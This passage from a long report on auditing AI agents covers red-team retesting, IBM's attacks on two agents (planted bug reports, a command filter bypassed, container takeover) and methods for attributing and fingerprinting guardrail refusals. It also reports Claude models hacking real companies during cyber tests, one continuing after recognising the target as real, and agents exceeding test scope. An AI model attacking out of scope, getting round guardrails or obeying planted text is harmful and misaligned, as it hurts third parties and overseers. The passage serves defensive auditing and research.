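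The shop first adds a system prompt instruction to use goodwill credits only for small sums. The tester repeats the 20 conversations and gets no improper payment. But when the auditor calls the tool directly, it pays $400 again. The auditor keeps the finding open because the limit still depends on the model following an instruction. For the second repair, engineers move the comparison in front of the payment system and remove the goodwill tool's separate key. The auditor tries both tools at $50, $50.01 and $400, and every payment above $50 now waits for an employee. The tester also tries 20 new conversations, and the auditor runs the 200 harmless requests again. The agent settles 190 of them, one fewer than before, which is too small a change to attribute to the repair. The auditor closes the finding for this version of the agent.

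The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, went through many such rounds with OpenAI between May and August 2025. It was testing the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from assisting biological misuse. Its testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again, with meetings about once a week. According to OpenAI, this work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in policy enforcement or more classifier training. UK AISI also found faults in the product's configuration that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation.

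OpenAI reports that by the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked across the whole system, and that they set off many alerts while developing it. This is better evidence of improvement than rerunning the original attacks would have been, since a developer can block a known attack without fixing the underlying weakness. But this is OpenAI's own summary of the results, and the testers had deeper access than an ordinary attacker would.

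### What IBM's testers found in two commercial products

Staufer and colleagues found that companies seldom publish outside tests of their agents. Most research on agent flaws concerns open-source software, which anyone can read. Developers of proprietary agents usually have stricter coding standards and formal reviews, so Eykholt and colleagues tested two proprietary products, which they don't name, to see whether they do better.

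The first was the bug-fixing assistant, which works on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. When an owner tags a bug report, the assistant looks for the fault and can propose a code change for the owner to review. The testers received the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and an isolated copy to attack. They say that this inside access only sped up their work, and that a determined attacker could have inferred similar information from outside. Because they had the access, the test doesn't show how long an outsider would have taken.

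Someone without permission to change the code could influence the assistant's proposed fix by filing a false bug report. When the report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report. The owner's approval was a weak defence because the assistant read text that the owner's screen did not display. The testers also got past a filter on the commands the assistant could run and took control of the container it ran in. From there they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories.

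The second product was a platform on which users build and publish their own chatbot agents. Eykholt and colleagues don't say what inside access they had to it. They excluded users deliberately building harmful agents, because that would not be a flaw in the platform. They tested whether users could reach parts of the platform that no agent should reach, and found that they could. The platform let users run any code and did little to contain it. In one test, the model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let users run their tools without involving the model, so its refusals offered no protection.

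Eykholt and colleagues say that many agent vulnerabilities belong to classes long known in other software, but don't count how many of their findings do. The table groups the main weaknesses they describe, and its last column is a judgement based on their descriptions.

| Weakness | Bug-fixing assistant | Agent-building platform | Familiar from older software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text steers the model | Yes | Not reported | No, though it resembles older injection flaws |
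| Model runs code it has identified as unsafe | Not reported | Yes | No |
| Reviewer can't see everything the agent reads | Yes | Not reported | Partly |
| Restrictions on commands or code are too weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Container gives poor isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code can connect freely to outside addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive internal data lies within reach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
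| Data remains between sessions | Not reported | Yes | Yes |

On this grouping, five of the eight weaknesses are old. A finer or coarser grouping would change the number, but much of the damage clearly came from ordinary faults that attackers could reach in a new way, through the language model.

The developers had thought about security. The assistant's team argued that an owner who tags a report consents to everything the agent then does. They also relied on cloud infrastructure that had served older applications well. Its monitoring raised no alarm during the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. The systems also did not always log the agent's reasoning and actions, which would have made it harder to work out afterwards why an agent misbehaved.

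To see whether agent security had improved since 2025, the team reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, one of the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues tested. They found many more defences than in the two products, including lists of approved users and tools, containers for running code, and malware scans of skills. But OpenClaw normally ran with the same privileges as its user and, without a sandbox around its main session, could alter its own code and settings. The approval lists were also so complicated that users could easily set them wrongly. An automated check might miss such mistakes, because settings can be valid without matching what the user intended.

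This comparison is between different products, so it can't show whether the developers of the original two fixed their flaws. Eykholt and colleagues reported the flaws to the people responsible but describe no retest. Two products are also too few to estimate how common such flaws are. The audits do establish that stricter development did not keep basic mistakes out of these two products.

### An automated audit from outside

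The IBM tests depended on skilled people and the owners' cooperation. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to work without inside access and to automate most of the work. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells this kind of testing. Their system takes a short description of an agent, generates hostile conversations of three to five turns, runs them against the agent and scores the results.

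The framework covers seven domains of risk: governance (mainly whether the agent pursues the goal its owner intended), output quality, tool misuse, privacy, reliability and observability, manipulative behaviour, and access control. Each domain has 120 scenarios. The team tested two agents, a restaurant receptionist that manages bookings and a stock adviser made up of three cooperating agents. It ran both on four models in turn: GPT-4.1 nano, Mistral Small, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2. A full set of tests would take 6,720 conversations, far more than a small team could conduct by hand.

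| Average risk score, 0 to 100 | Restaurant receptionist | Stock adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| Output quality | 26.25 | 42.50 |
| Tool misuse | 15.00 | 28.75 |
| Privacy | 37.50 | 65.00 |
| Reliability and observability | 21.25 | 33.75 |
| Manipulative behaviour | 31.25 | 46.25 |
| Access control | 18.75 | 11.25 |

To produce these scores, Kumar and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, answer five to seven yes-or-no questions about what went wrong in each conversation. The scores are based on the share of "yes" answers, so although the paper presents them as percentages of risk, a privacy score of 65 doesn't mean that 65% of the attacks obtained private data. People then reviewed conversations with high scores, and the formula gave extra weight to the findings they confirmed. This review could catch false alarms, but it was less likely to catch harmful conversations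 that GPT-4o had wrongly scored low. In a separate check of 200 responses per system, GPT-4o and the human reviewers agreed less often on borderline cases.

The choice of scenarios also pushed the scores up. The team first tried each scenario on a baseline agent with strong safety instructions and replaced any that produced no worrying response. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the resulting scores don't estimate how often ordinary attacks succeed. The average for the stock adviser's access-control tests, however, is too low, because Kimi K2 crashed during them and the team recorded the crashes as zero risk. Without that zero, the average would be 15 instead of 11.25.

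Kumar and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture affects its risks more than its model does, but the evidence is thin. The two agents differed in their tasks, tools and software frameworks as well as in the number of agents they contained, so any of these could explain the gap between them. The model also mattered a lot in at least one domain. The stock adviser scored 85 for manipulative behaviour on GPT-4.1 nano, against an average of about 33 on the other three models.

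Both agents were demonstrations, and the study didn't test whether common defences would have stopped the attacks. An auditor could still use a system like this at the scenario stage to search widely and cheaply for conversations to examine more closely. It might find a chat in which the refund agent claims to have paid $180. The auditor would then have to check the payment records, because an agent can report a payment that never happened.

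### Why the test itself needs containing

Security tests can harm people who are not involved in them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The models were meant to find hidden information inside a fictional network built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

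In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued after its written reasoning showed it had recognised the system as real. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

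Anthropic found the six runs by reviewing 141,006 runs in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) relies on Anthropic's disclosure, so it adds no independent check. The evaluation organisation METR was still investigating in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI (2026) provides some support, reporting that one of its own models also attacked a real website during an Irregular test, after a similar coincidence of names.

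A correctly configured network would not have prevented every incident that summer. In a July test, UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. UK AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute has since tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its evaluations.

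These tests measured what models could do with some of their safeguards removed. An audit of a deployed agent normally leaves the safeguards on, and Anthropic says that those on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. The shop's audit therefore carries a different risk, but not a negligible one, because the refund agent already holds a key to the payment system and can write to customers, so it could do harm without breaking into anything. The auditor may also use a second agent to attack the first, as CAISI did when it used ChatGPT Agent to help look for flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

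The new guidance mostly asks for several barriers, whereas the summer's tests relied on one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced safeguards. Before each evaluation, they should check that the sandbox is sealed. They should also check that the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around its limits. The instructions should tell the model that it must not access the internet, rather than that it cannot. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

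NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend a strict list of permitted network addresses and tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit any misconfiguration. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises organisations to use short-lived credentials, test their emergency shutdown and avoid relying on prompts alone.

For the refund agent, the auditor would use a copy connected to a dummy payment system and an email server that delivers only to test inboxes. Before the first attack, the auditor would try to email a real customer from the copy and confirm that the message is not delivered. Using a copy makes the audit slightly less realistic, since it can differ from the live agent. The auditor can reduce this problem by comparing the copy's settings with the live agent's and then running a few harmless transactions on the live system.

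SC Media's commentator adds that the test environment can be wrong even when the contract defines the scope correctly. If a tester discovers a faulty setup three months later, the client needs to know whether its own tests used that setup, so the auditor should record the configuration of every run.

### Testing without permission

An outsider who tests the shop's agent without permission may break its terms of service and lose access to it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the rules and account bans AI companies use against misuse also discourage good-faith safety research. It proposes a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to punish such research. None of the seven leading developers it examined offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, though their policies may have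 changed since 2024.

Breaking a website's terms is mainly a matter between the user and the company, but unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime. The main US law on such access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2022, the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people under the act for good-faith security research. The policy reassures researchers, but it applies only to federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue. It was also unclear how far the policy covered AI, because someone who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice may not have found a security flaw in the usual sense. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, had pressed the department for guidance on this.

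US copyright law raises a separate problem because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks. Alger (2024) reports that the US Copyright Office said common AI research techniques don't violate that section. Researchers could still face questions about terms of service or unauthorised access. Other countries also have their own laws, so a researcher can't assume that testing a hosted agent is lawful everywhere it has servers or users.

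Companies can remove some of the doubt themselves. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that companies can adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, makes limited exceptions to any terms of service that would interfere with that research, and agrees not to take legal action. HackerOne has a commercial interest, since clearer permission makes its testing services easier to sell. IBM (2025) has its own policy for good-faith security research, which requires testers to avoid harm and to use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. But the policy defines this research as a search for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may leave out some tests for harmful answers.

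Such promises are voluntary and poorly suited to agents whose layers have different owners. HackerOne's wording covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, and only research reported while the company's programme is active. If the shop adopted it, a researcher could test the shop's own prompt and payment rules with some confidence. But the test messages would also pass through the vendor's guardrail and the developer's model, and the shop cannot waive the terms those companies set.

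## When an agent refuses, can an auditor tell which layer refused?

An auditor can usually tell which layer refused if the agent blocks requests outright. An auditor who can only send messages can compare the agent's responses to harmless and hostile requests. In a laboratory test, this method separated guardrail blocks from model refusals with few mistakes. An auditor with the shop's logs can count the two directly. Both methods work less well when a layer rewrites an answer or passes the request to another model, because there may be no refusal to detect.

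### Why the source of a refusal matters

Suppose the refund agent refuses 95 of 100 hostile test messages. The guardrail the shop rents blocked 15 of them and the main model refused the other 80, but the shop credits the guardrail for the whole result. If the shop later moves to a cheaper model with weaker safety training, most of those 80 refusals could disappear, even though the guardrail works as before.

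*0%, 45%, or 99%* reports a test of two open models on 100 harmful requests placed in images. Each model was behind WildGuard, a text-only guardrail that never received the images and so blocked none of the requests. InternVL3-8B gave 7 harmful answers and Pixtral-12B gave 59. An auditor who tested only the InternVL3-8B system might have concluded that WildGuard handled images well.

The repair also depends on which layer refused. If the refund agent turns away honest claims because the guardrail flags angry language, the shop can ask the vendor to adjust the guardrail. If the model is refusing them, the shop has to change the system prompt or the model. Hackett and Garraghan (2026) point out in *Behind the Refusal* that the methods that get past a guardrail can differ a lot from those that get past a model's training. A tester who misreads a refusal may therefore spend the whole audit on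 the wrong layer, and the failure to break in will look like better evidence of security than it is.

### Comparing harmless and hostile requests from outside

Hackett and Garraghan's method needs no prior knowledge of the system and uses only what comes back through the API, the interface through which programs send it requests. The work comes from Lancaster University and the AI security company Mindgard, whose *Behind the Refusal* (2026) describes the procedure.

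The tester first sends harmless prompts on varied subjects to learn how the system normally responds. Three sets of hostile prompts follow, covering prompt injection, toxic content and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. The researchers chose hostile prompts that a guardrail should catch but that were less likely to make the model itself refuse. They then compared three kinds of signal:

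- **HTTP signals** come from the protocol that carries web traffic. They include the status code (200 means success), the headers, which hold technical details, and the structure of the response.
- **Lexical signals** are in the wording, such as an explicit notice of a block or the same stock sentence returned many times.
- **Timing signals** are the total response time and the estimated time per token, a token being a word or part of one. A block can arrive sooner than an answer because the model never starts writing.

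The researchers used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for measurements such as response time. At each possible time, the test compares the fraction of harmless responses that had arrived by then with the fraction of hostile ones. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions, which is 0 if the two sets of times match exactly and 1 if every response in one group arrived before any in the other. The researchers used Fisher's exact test for features that are either present or absent, such as an unusual status code.

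The signals that accompany blocks form a fingerprint, which the tester can use to classify later refusals.

### Fisher's test by hand

Suppose an auditor sends ten harmless and ten hostile requests, and a block notice appears in all ten hostile responses and none of the harmless ones. If the notices had nothing to do with the type of request, any ten of the 20 responses would have been equally likely to contain them. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten responses from 20, and only one selects all ten hostile ones, so the probability of this result by chance is about 0.000005. This is a one-sided p-value because it counts only results in which hostile requests receive more block notices.

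Suppose only three hostile requests get a block notice. There are 1,140 ways to choose three responses from 20, and 120 of them include only responses to hostile requests. The p-value is 120 divided by 1,140, or about 0.11, which is above the conventional limit of 0.05. The auditor would have no statistical grounds for reporting a guardrail, even though one had blocked three requests.

| Hostile requests blocked, out of 10 | One-sided p-value if no harmless request out of 10 is blocked |
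|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.000005 |

A short run can therefore miss a guardrail that blocks only part of a category. If the guardrail stops 30% of the hostile prompts in a category, a run of ten has only about a 35% chance of producing the four blocks needed for a p-value below 0.05. Doubling the run to 20 prompts helps considerably. Six blocks in 20 against none in 20 is the same 30% rate, but the p-value falls to about 0.01.

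The auditor also has to correct for multiple tests, because checking several signals in three categories makes at least one low p-value more likely by chance. Hackett and Garraghan adjusted their p-values for this, and the resulting q-values were below 0.001.

Even a tiny p-value shows only that the system responded differently to the two groups. A model with no guardrail may also refuse all ten hostile requests and none of the harmless ones, which would give the same p-value of 0.000005 if the auditor counted refusals of any kind. To infer a guardrail, the auditor needs a signal that a model would be unlikely to produce by itself, such as a changed status code or an identical sentence each time, and hostile prompts that the model would normally answer.

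### How well the method worked

The researchers tested 162 configurations, combining nine guardrails, six ways of returning a block and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each run used 40 prompts, ten harmless and ten from each of the three hostile sets. The method found the guardrail in all 162 configurations.

Simpler methods did worse. HTTP signals alone gave 67% accuracy, because some ways of blocking leave the HTTP layer unchanged. Using a language model to judge the response text gave 86% accuracy, but this method also falsely detected a guardrail in 33% of the control systems, which had none. An auditor who guesses the source of a refusal from its style could make the same mistake.

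Mindgard reports no false alarms from the full method on the controls, but doesn't say how many controls there were. There may have been only three, one unguarded system for each model, since the 33% figure would fit one false alarm in three. If so, zero false alarms is weak evidence of a low rate, because a method with a true false alarm rate of 60% would still get all three right about one time in 16. Without knowing the rate, an auditor would find a positive result on an unknown agent hard to interpret. A larger set of unguarded models, including some that refuse often and in repetitive wording, would be a much better test.

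The 162 configurations cover only nine guardrails, each tested 18 times, so they also provide less evidence than 162 independent tests would. They do show that the method handles six forms of block.

Besides detection, the researchers tested refusal attribution by using the fingerprints to classify responses to 100 prompts not used to create them. They report an average F1 score of 98%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of refusals labelled as guardrail blocks that really were blocks, and recall, the share of real blocks that the method labelled correctly. For example, if a guardrail made 50 blocks and the method labelled 50 refusals as blocks, 49 of them correctly, then precision, recall and F1 would all be 98%.

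F1 drops sharply if either precision or recall is poor. A method that labelled every refusal as a block would have perfect recall, but if only half were blocks, its precision would be 50% and its F1 67%. Blocks were perfectly separated from other refusals for five of the nine guardrails. If the 98% is a plain average over all nine, the other four averaged about 95%, so an auditor can expect some wrong labels with certain products.

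The method also estimated which kinds of content each guardrail blocks, and the results broadly matched the vendors' descriptions. The one surprise was that a classifier sold as a prompt injection detector also reacted slightly to jailbreaks. This may be a side effect of its training, since the two kinds of text overlap. An auditor could use this kind of comparison to check a vendor's claims about what a guardrail covers.

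It is harder to tell which layer refused in a customer-facing agent than in these test systems. The shop's harness may turn every error into the same polite sentence with a status code of 200. This would remove the HTTP signals and could make a provider's filter look like the shop's own guardrail. An output guardrail acts after the model has written its answer, so its blocks need not arrive early. If the shop had a language model write a new apology for each block, the lexical signals would be weaker too.

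### Why timing is the weakest signal

Mindgard found HTTP and lexical signals more reliable than timing, which sometimes suggested a guardrail where none existed. This can happen because an unprotected model may answer a hostile prompt briefly, and therefore quickly.

*CacheProbe* (2026), an audit of whether gateways to AI models keep customers' stored prompts separate, applied the same Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the time before the first token arrived. Because network delays add noise to these timings, the researchers accepted a difference only if the p-value was below 0.00000001. Ten prompts in each group could not meet that standard. Even if every response to a hostile prompt arrived before every response to a harmless one, the two-sided p-value would be 2 in 184,756, or about 0.00001. An auditor would need at least 16 prompts in each group, even with no overlap in their timings.

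Some providers state in the response data how much of a prompt came from the cache, and *CacheProbe* treated this as ground truth. An auditor investigating refusals should likewise look for an explicit label before turning to timing.

A guardrail can also slow responses down. According to OpenAI's documentation on safety checks, the company may delay a streamed response to a user who might be violating its policies while it runs extra checks. The user then receives the full response if the checks pass and no text if they fail. Because the delay applies to a suspected user, an auditor's hostile prompts could slow harmless ones sent later from the same account. Mixing the two kinds of prompt in random order would keep the auditor from mistaking this delay for a difference between them, but might hide the delay altogether. The auditor could detect it by comparing response times with those of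 a separate account that sends only harmless prompts.

### Counting blocks from inside

An auditor with the shop's logs can tell which layer refused without a fingerprint. A request that the input guardrail blocks never reaches the main model, so the same refusal can't come from both layers. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the researchers count a block whenever the response exactly matches the guardrail's stock reply. A language model then judges which of the remaining responses are refusals. The guardrail's share of refusals is the number of blocks divided by the number of all refusals.

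The count uses responses that any such test already stores, so it needs no new queries. The match has to be exact, because a search for similar wording would count some of the model's own refusals as blocks.

The researchers applied this to WildGuard in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, with 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and disguise. The guardrail's share depended almost entirely on the text it was given.

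| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guardrail's share | Possible in deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% | Yes |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% | Yes |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% | No |

The first two settings can occur at any company. An attacker can send an image instead of text, which leaves a text-only guardrail with nothing to check. An attacker can also disguise a request by rewriting it, and the guardrail then receives the disguised version, just as the model does.

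The third setting can arise only in a test, where the tester has both the original benchmark request and the disguised version made from it. If the test program gives the original to the guardrail and the disguised version to the model, the guardrail gets information it would not have in deployment. The attack succeeded in 25% to 48% of cases when WildGuard checked the disguised requests, and in 1% when it checked the originals. A reader who saw only the 1% would naturally assume that the guardrail was very good at detecting disguised requests.

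The researchers read the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the two versions side by side without marking which one the attacker sends, which makes this mistake easy to make. They measured inflated results in their own experiments but found none in other published work, so they describe the problem as a hazard. An auditor can check for it by asking the vendor exactly what text its guardrail read in the test that produced its advertised score.

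The pattern held when the team registered its predictions and then tested them on 20 further combinations, and again when it repeated the main comparison. But the shares in the table come from one guardrail and two fairly small open models, so the 41% to 45% range can't be used to estimate how much a commercial guardrail contributes.

The same method can reveal differences in which layer refused that the total number of refusals would hide. When 100 harmful requests in images were sent to InternVL3-8B, a system with a guardrail that can read images refused all 100, and the guardrail produced 99 of those refusals. A system with a text-only guardrail refused 91, and none of those refusals came from the guardrail.

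### A share of refusals is not a measure of harm prevented

An input guardrail acts before the model, so it gets credit for every request that both layers would have refused. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful plain-text requests in front of both models. Without it, InternVL3-8B gave 5 harmful answers and Pixtral-12B gave 45, so the guardrail prevented only that many harmful answers in each system.

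The disguised requests show a similar gap. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 in each set of 100, but the number of harmful answers fell by only 9 to 20. For the other blocked requests, the model would have refused anyway or given a harmless answer. A system with a low share can also be safe if the model refuses nearly everything it should.

The share also doesn't show whether the refusals were justified, since a guardrail that blocked every request would have a share of 100%. In the plain-text tests, WildGuard blocked 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen because they looked suspicious, and 13 of 100 ordinary harmless ones.

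To find out how much harm the shop's guardrail prevents, the auditor can run the same requests through a test copy of the agent with the guardrail on and then off. The difference in the number of harmful answers or improper payments is how many the guardrail prevents with that particular model. An outsider can't run this comparison because they can't switch the guardrail off.

Even a count made from inside the system is incomplete if a third party also refuses requests. When the researchers sent one type of disguised request to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's own filter returned empty responses to 82% to 93% of them, whichever defence the researchers had added. They counted the empty responses as refusals and left those cases out of their main analysis of that defence. An auditor who assumed every refusal came from either the shop's guardrail or the model would have wrongly attributed the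 filter's refusals to the model.

### Layers that rewrite answers

Some layers protect users without refusing anything. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, updated in May 2026, describes guardrails that can block content or sanitise it. When the shop's output guardrail removes an address from a reply, the customer sees an ordinary answer, and an auditor who counts only refusals misses the intervention.

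The omission can be large. SemanticSmooth, one defence tested in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, has the model answer several paraphrases of a request and then chooses among the answers by majority vote. With InternVL3-8B, it cut harmful answers from 57 to 2 in 100 for one type of disguise, and from 39 to 30 for another. It never blocks a request, so the researchers could not calculate a share for it and instead compared harmful answers with and without the defence. An auditor of the shop's agent can do the same or, if the log keeps both, compare the model's original answer with the one the customer received.

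### Requests that go to another model

Providers now also offer a fallback, in which a second model answers a request that a guardrail has declined. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, have safety classifiers that can decline a request, though another Claude model can usually still answer it. In the version of the guide for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tells developers they can name a fallback model in the request and let the API handle the retry.

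A classifier's refusal arrives as a normal response rather than an error, so a test that looked only for HTTP errors would miss it. The response has its stop reason set to "refusal" and includes a category for the policy area. In a sample from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the response has no text, but a separate field contains the category "cyber" and an explanation that the request triggered restrictions on cyber content. Anyone who can read that field can easily tell which layer refused.

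According to Anthropic's billing guide for fallbacks, refusals by the model itself carry the same stop reason as classifier blocks, and the category identifies the classifier responsible for a block. But according to the documentation for UK AISI's evaluation software, the category can be empty when a classifier's refusal fits no named policy area, so an empty category doesn't prove that the model refused. The software also records the stop reason as "content_filter", so an auditor who combines logs could count the same event under two names.

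When fallback is on, an auditor may not see the classifier's refusals. Suppose the shop has enabled it and an auditor sends 100 hostile requests. The provider's classifier declines 40, of which the fallback model answers 30 and refuses 10. The main model receives the other 60 and refuses 20. The auditor sees 30 refusals, all written by a model, and would calculate a guardrail share of 0% even though a guardrail intervened 40 times. The auditor would also attribute the fallback model's 10 refusals to the main model.

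Anthropic's API marks responses that went through its automatic fallback, so the shop can tell what happened if its harness keeps the marking. An outsider might notice traces of a retry in the timing or style of the answer. But Hackett and Garraghan's results are for systems that block, so their 98% may not hold for systems that reroute.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how its coding product, Codex, rerouted requests from GPT-5.3-Codex users to another model when their activity raised cybersecurity concerns. When OpenAI wrote that page, only an early test version of the Codex command-line tool told users about the switch, though other versions were due to do so within days. The checks mostly applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to move to checking individual requests.

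Account-level rerouting makes it less useful to compare harmless and hostile prompts. If all of a flagged account's prompts go to the fallback model, both kinds get the same treatment and their responses may not differ. The auditor would do better to compare the flagged account with a fresh one, or responses from before and after the switch.

Rules can also differ between products from one provider. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* applies to the API, where suspicious activity can trigger a "cyber_policy" error or a temporary loss of access to the model. If a company does not give each user a separate identifier, the whole company may lose access. An auditor who lost access would see every later request fail, even harmless ones, and might mistake the suspension for a very strict guardrail.

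A refusal can also begin partway through an answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that stop a response while the model is still writing it. In agents that Anthropic hosts, the turn then ends and the session goes idle. A program that detected refusals by searching for apologetic phrases could count the half-finished text as an answer and the idle session as a technical fault.

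For each test request, the auditor should therefore record which model answered, the stop reason and any category, and whether the text changed after the model wrote it. In the shop's audit, this requires the raw API responses as well as the chat transcripts. Running the hostile requests once with fallback on and once with it off would show how many answers came from requests that the first model's classifier had declined.

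## Can an auditor tell which guardrail is installed?

An auditor can test whether an agent runs a particular guardrail if the auditor has a copy of that guardrail for comparison. In laboratory experiments, a test of this kind was right every time. But the guardrails in those experiments were open models that anyone can download, and the shop rents its guardrail from a vendor. For the refund agent, the test could show at most that the vendor probably built its product from an open model on the auditor's list.

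AP-Test, developed by Yang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, tests which guardrail an agent is running. They released a first version of their paper in February 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in July 2026. Each candidate guardrail has its own set of probes, which are harmless requests that it wrongly flags and other guardrails pass. An agent that refuses most of the LlamaGuard3 probes, for example, probably runs LlamaGuard3. Hackett and Garraghan's method addresses the separate question of whether the agent has any guardrail at all.

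### Why guardrails are hard to identify

Yang and colleagues give four reasons why existing methods for identifying a language model from its answers don't carry over to guardrails.

A guardrail gives one of two verdicts, safe or unsafe. Most guardrails flag a plainly hostile message, so a refusal reveals little about which one is installed. Guardrails differ more in their mistakes. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, WildGuard wrongly blocked 78 of 100 harmless requests that looked suspicious, while LlamaGuard3 blocked only about 10 of the same 100.

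Other layers can also mask the guardrail, because the main model or a second guardrail may refuse a probe in the same words.

The auditor doesn't know the guardrail's position either, and doesn't write the text that an output guardrail reads. AP-Test therefore has one test for each position.

The last difficulty is setting the threshold for a match. Earlier methods for language models set it by running the test on a collection of other models, so a different collection could have produced a different threshold. Yang and colleagues wanted a score that depends only on the candidate.

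### The match score

The auditor first sends the probes to a private copy of the candidate and records the share it flags, r_t. This baseline matters because a guardrail doesn't flag every probe meant for it. In one experiment, an agent with LlamaGuard3 refused only 66% of the LlamaGuard3 probes. The auditor then sends the same probes to the agent and records the share it refuses, r. The match score is:

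(min(r, r_t) / r_t)^λ

Taking the smaller of r and r_t caps the score at 1. The exponent λ lowers the score of a partial match. Yang and colleagues set λ to 2 and count any score above 0.5 as a match. In the first version of the paper, they call the same quantity "normalized distance".

Suppose the auditor's copy flags 90% of the probes, so that r_t is 0.90, and the auditor sends 50 probes to the agent.

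| Probes refused, out of 50 | r | Match score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.11 | No match |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.44 | No match |
| 31 | 0.62 | 0.47 | No match |
| 32 | 0.64 | 0.51 | Match |
| 45 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Match |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Match |

Two answers can change the verdict, since an agent that refuses 32 probes is a match and one that refuses 30 is not. An auditor could easily get two answers wrong on a deployed agent, for example by counting a network fault or a refusal by the main model as a block by the guardrail. A report should therefore give the number of refusals and the score, because "match" alone doesn't show how close the result was.

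### Why the test needs control requests

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem, which is that an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score regardless of which guardrail it runs. The formula measures how far the agent is from one that refuses nothing, so refusals raise the score whatever causes them.

A customer service agent could easily refuse every probe. If the refund agent has a relevance check that turns away questions unrelated to orders, it may do this and score 1.00 for every candidate on the list. The same would happen if the agent's provider had suspended the auditor's account.

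The auditor therefore needs control requests, which are harmless requests that resemble the probes but that the candidate lets through. Suppose the agent refuses 45 of 50 probes. If it also refuses 44 of 50 controls, the score of 1.00 is worthless as evidence. If it refuses only one control, the score is good evidence that the candidate or something similar is installed.

Some controls require no extra messages to the agent. For example, the auditor can compare the agent's verdicts with those of their own copy of the candidate, probe by probe. When r_t is 0.66, that copy passes 17 of the 50 probes. If the agent refuses those 17 as well, something other than an unchanged copy of the candidate is refusing them. The match score can't show this because it ignores which probes the agent refused and discards any refusals above the candidate's own rate.

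Ordinary questions make poor controls, because a guardrail that rarely flags them can still react to probes meant for other guardrails. LlamaGuard3 raised far fewer false alarms than WildGuard on the harmless requests in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Yet in AP-Test's input experiments, it reacted more than WildGuard to probes meant for other guardrails, with scores of up to 0.22 against 0.06.

Yang and colleagues could check for other causes of refusal in the laboratory by testing an agent with no guardrail. It scored 0.00 for all four candidates, so its main model wasn't refusing the probes. An outside auditor can't repeat that check because they can't remove the shop's guardrail.

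### What the experiments found

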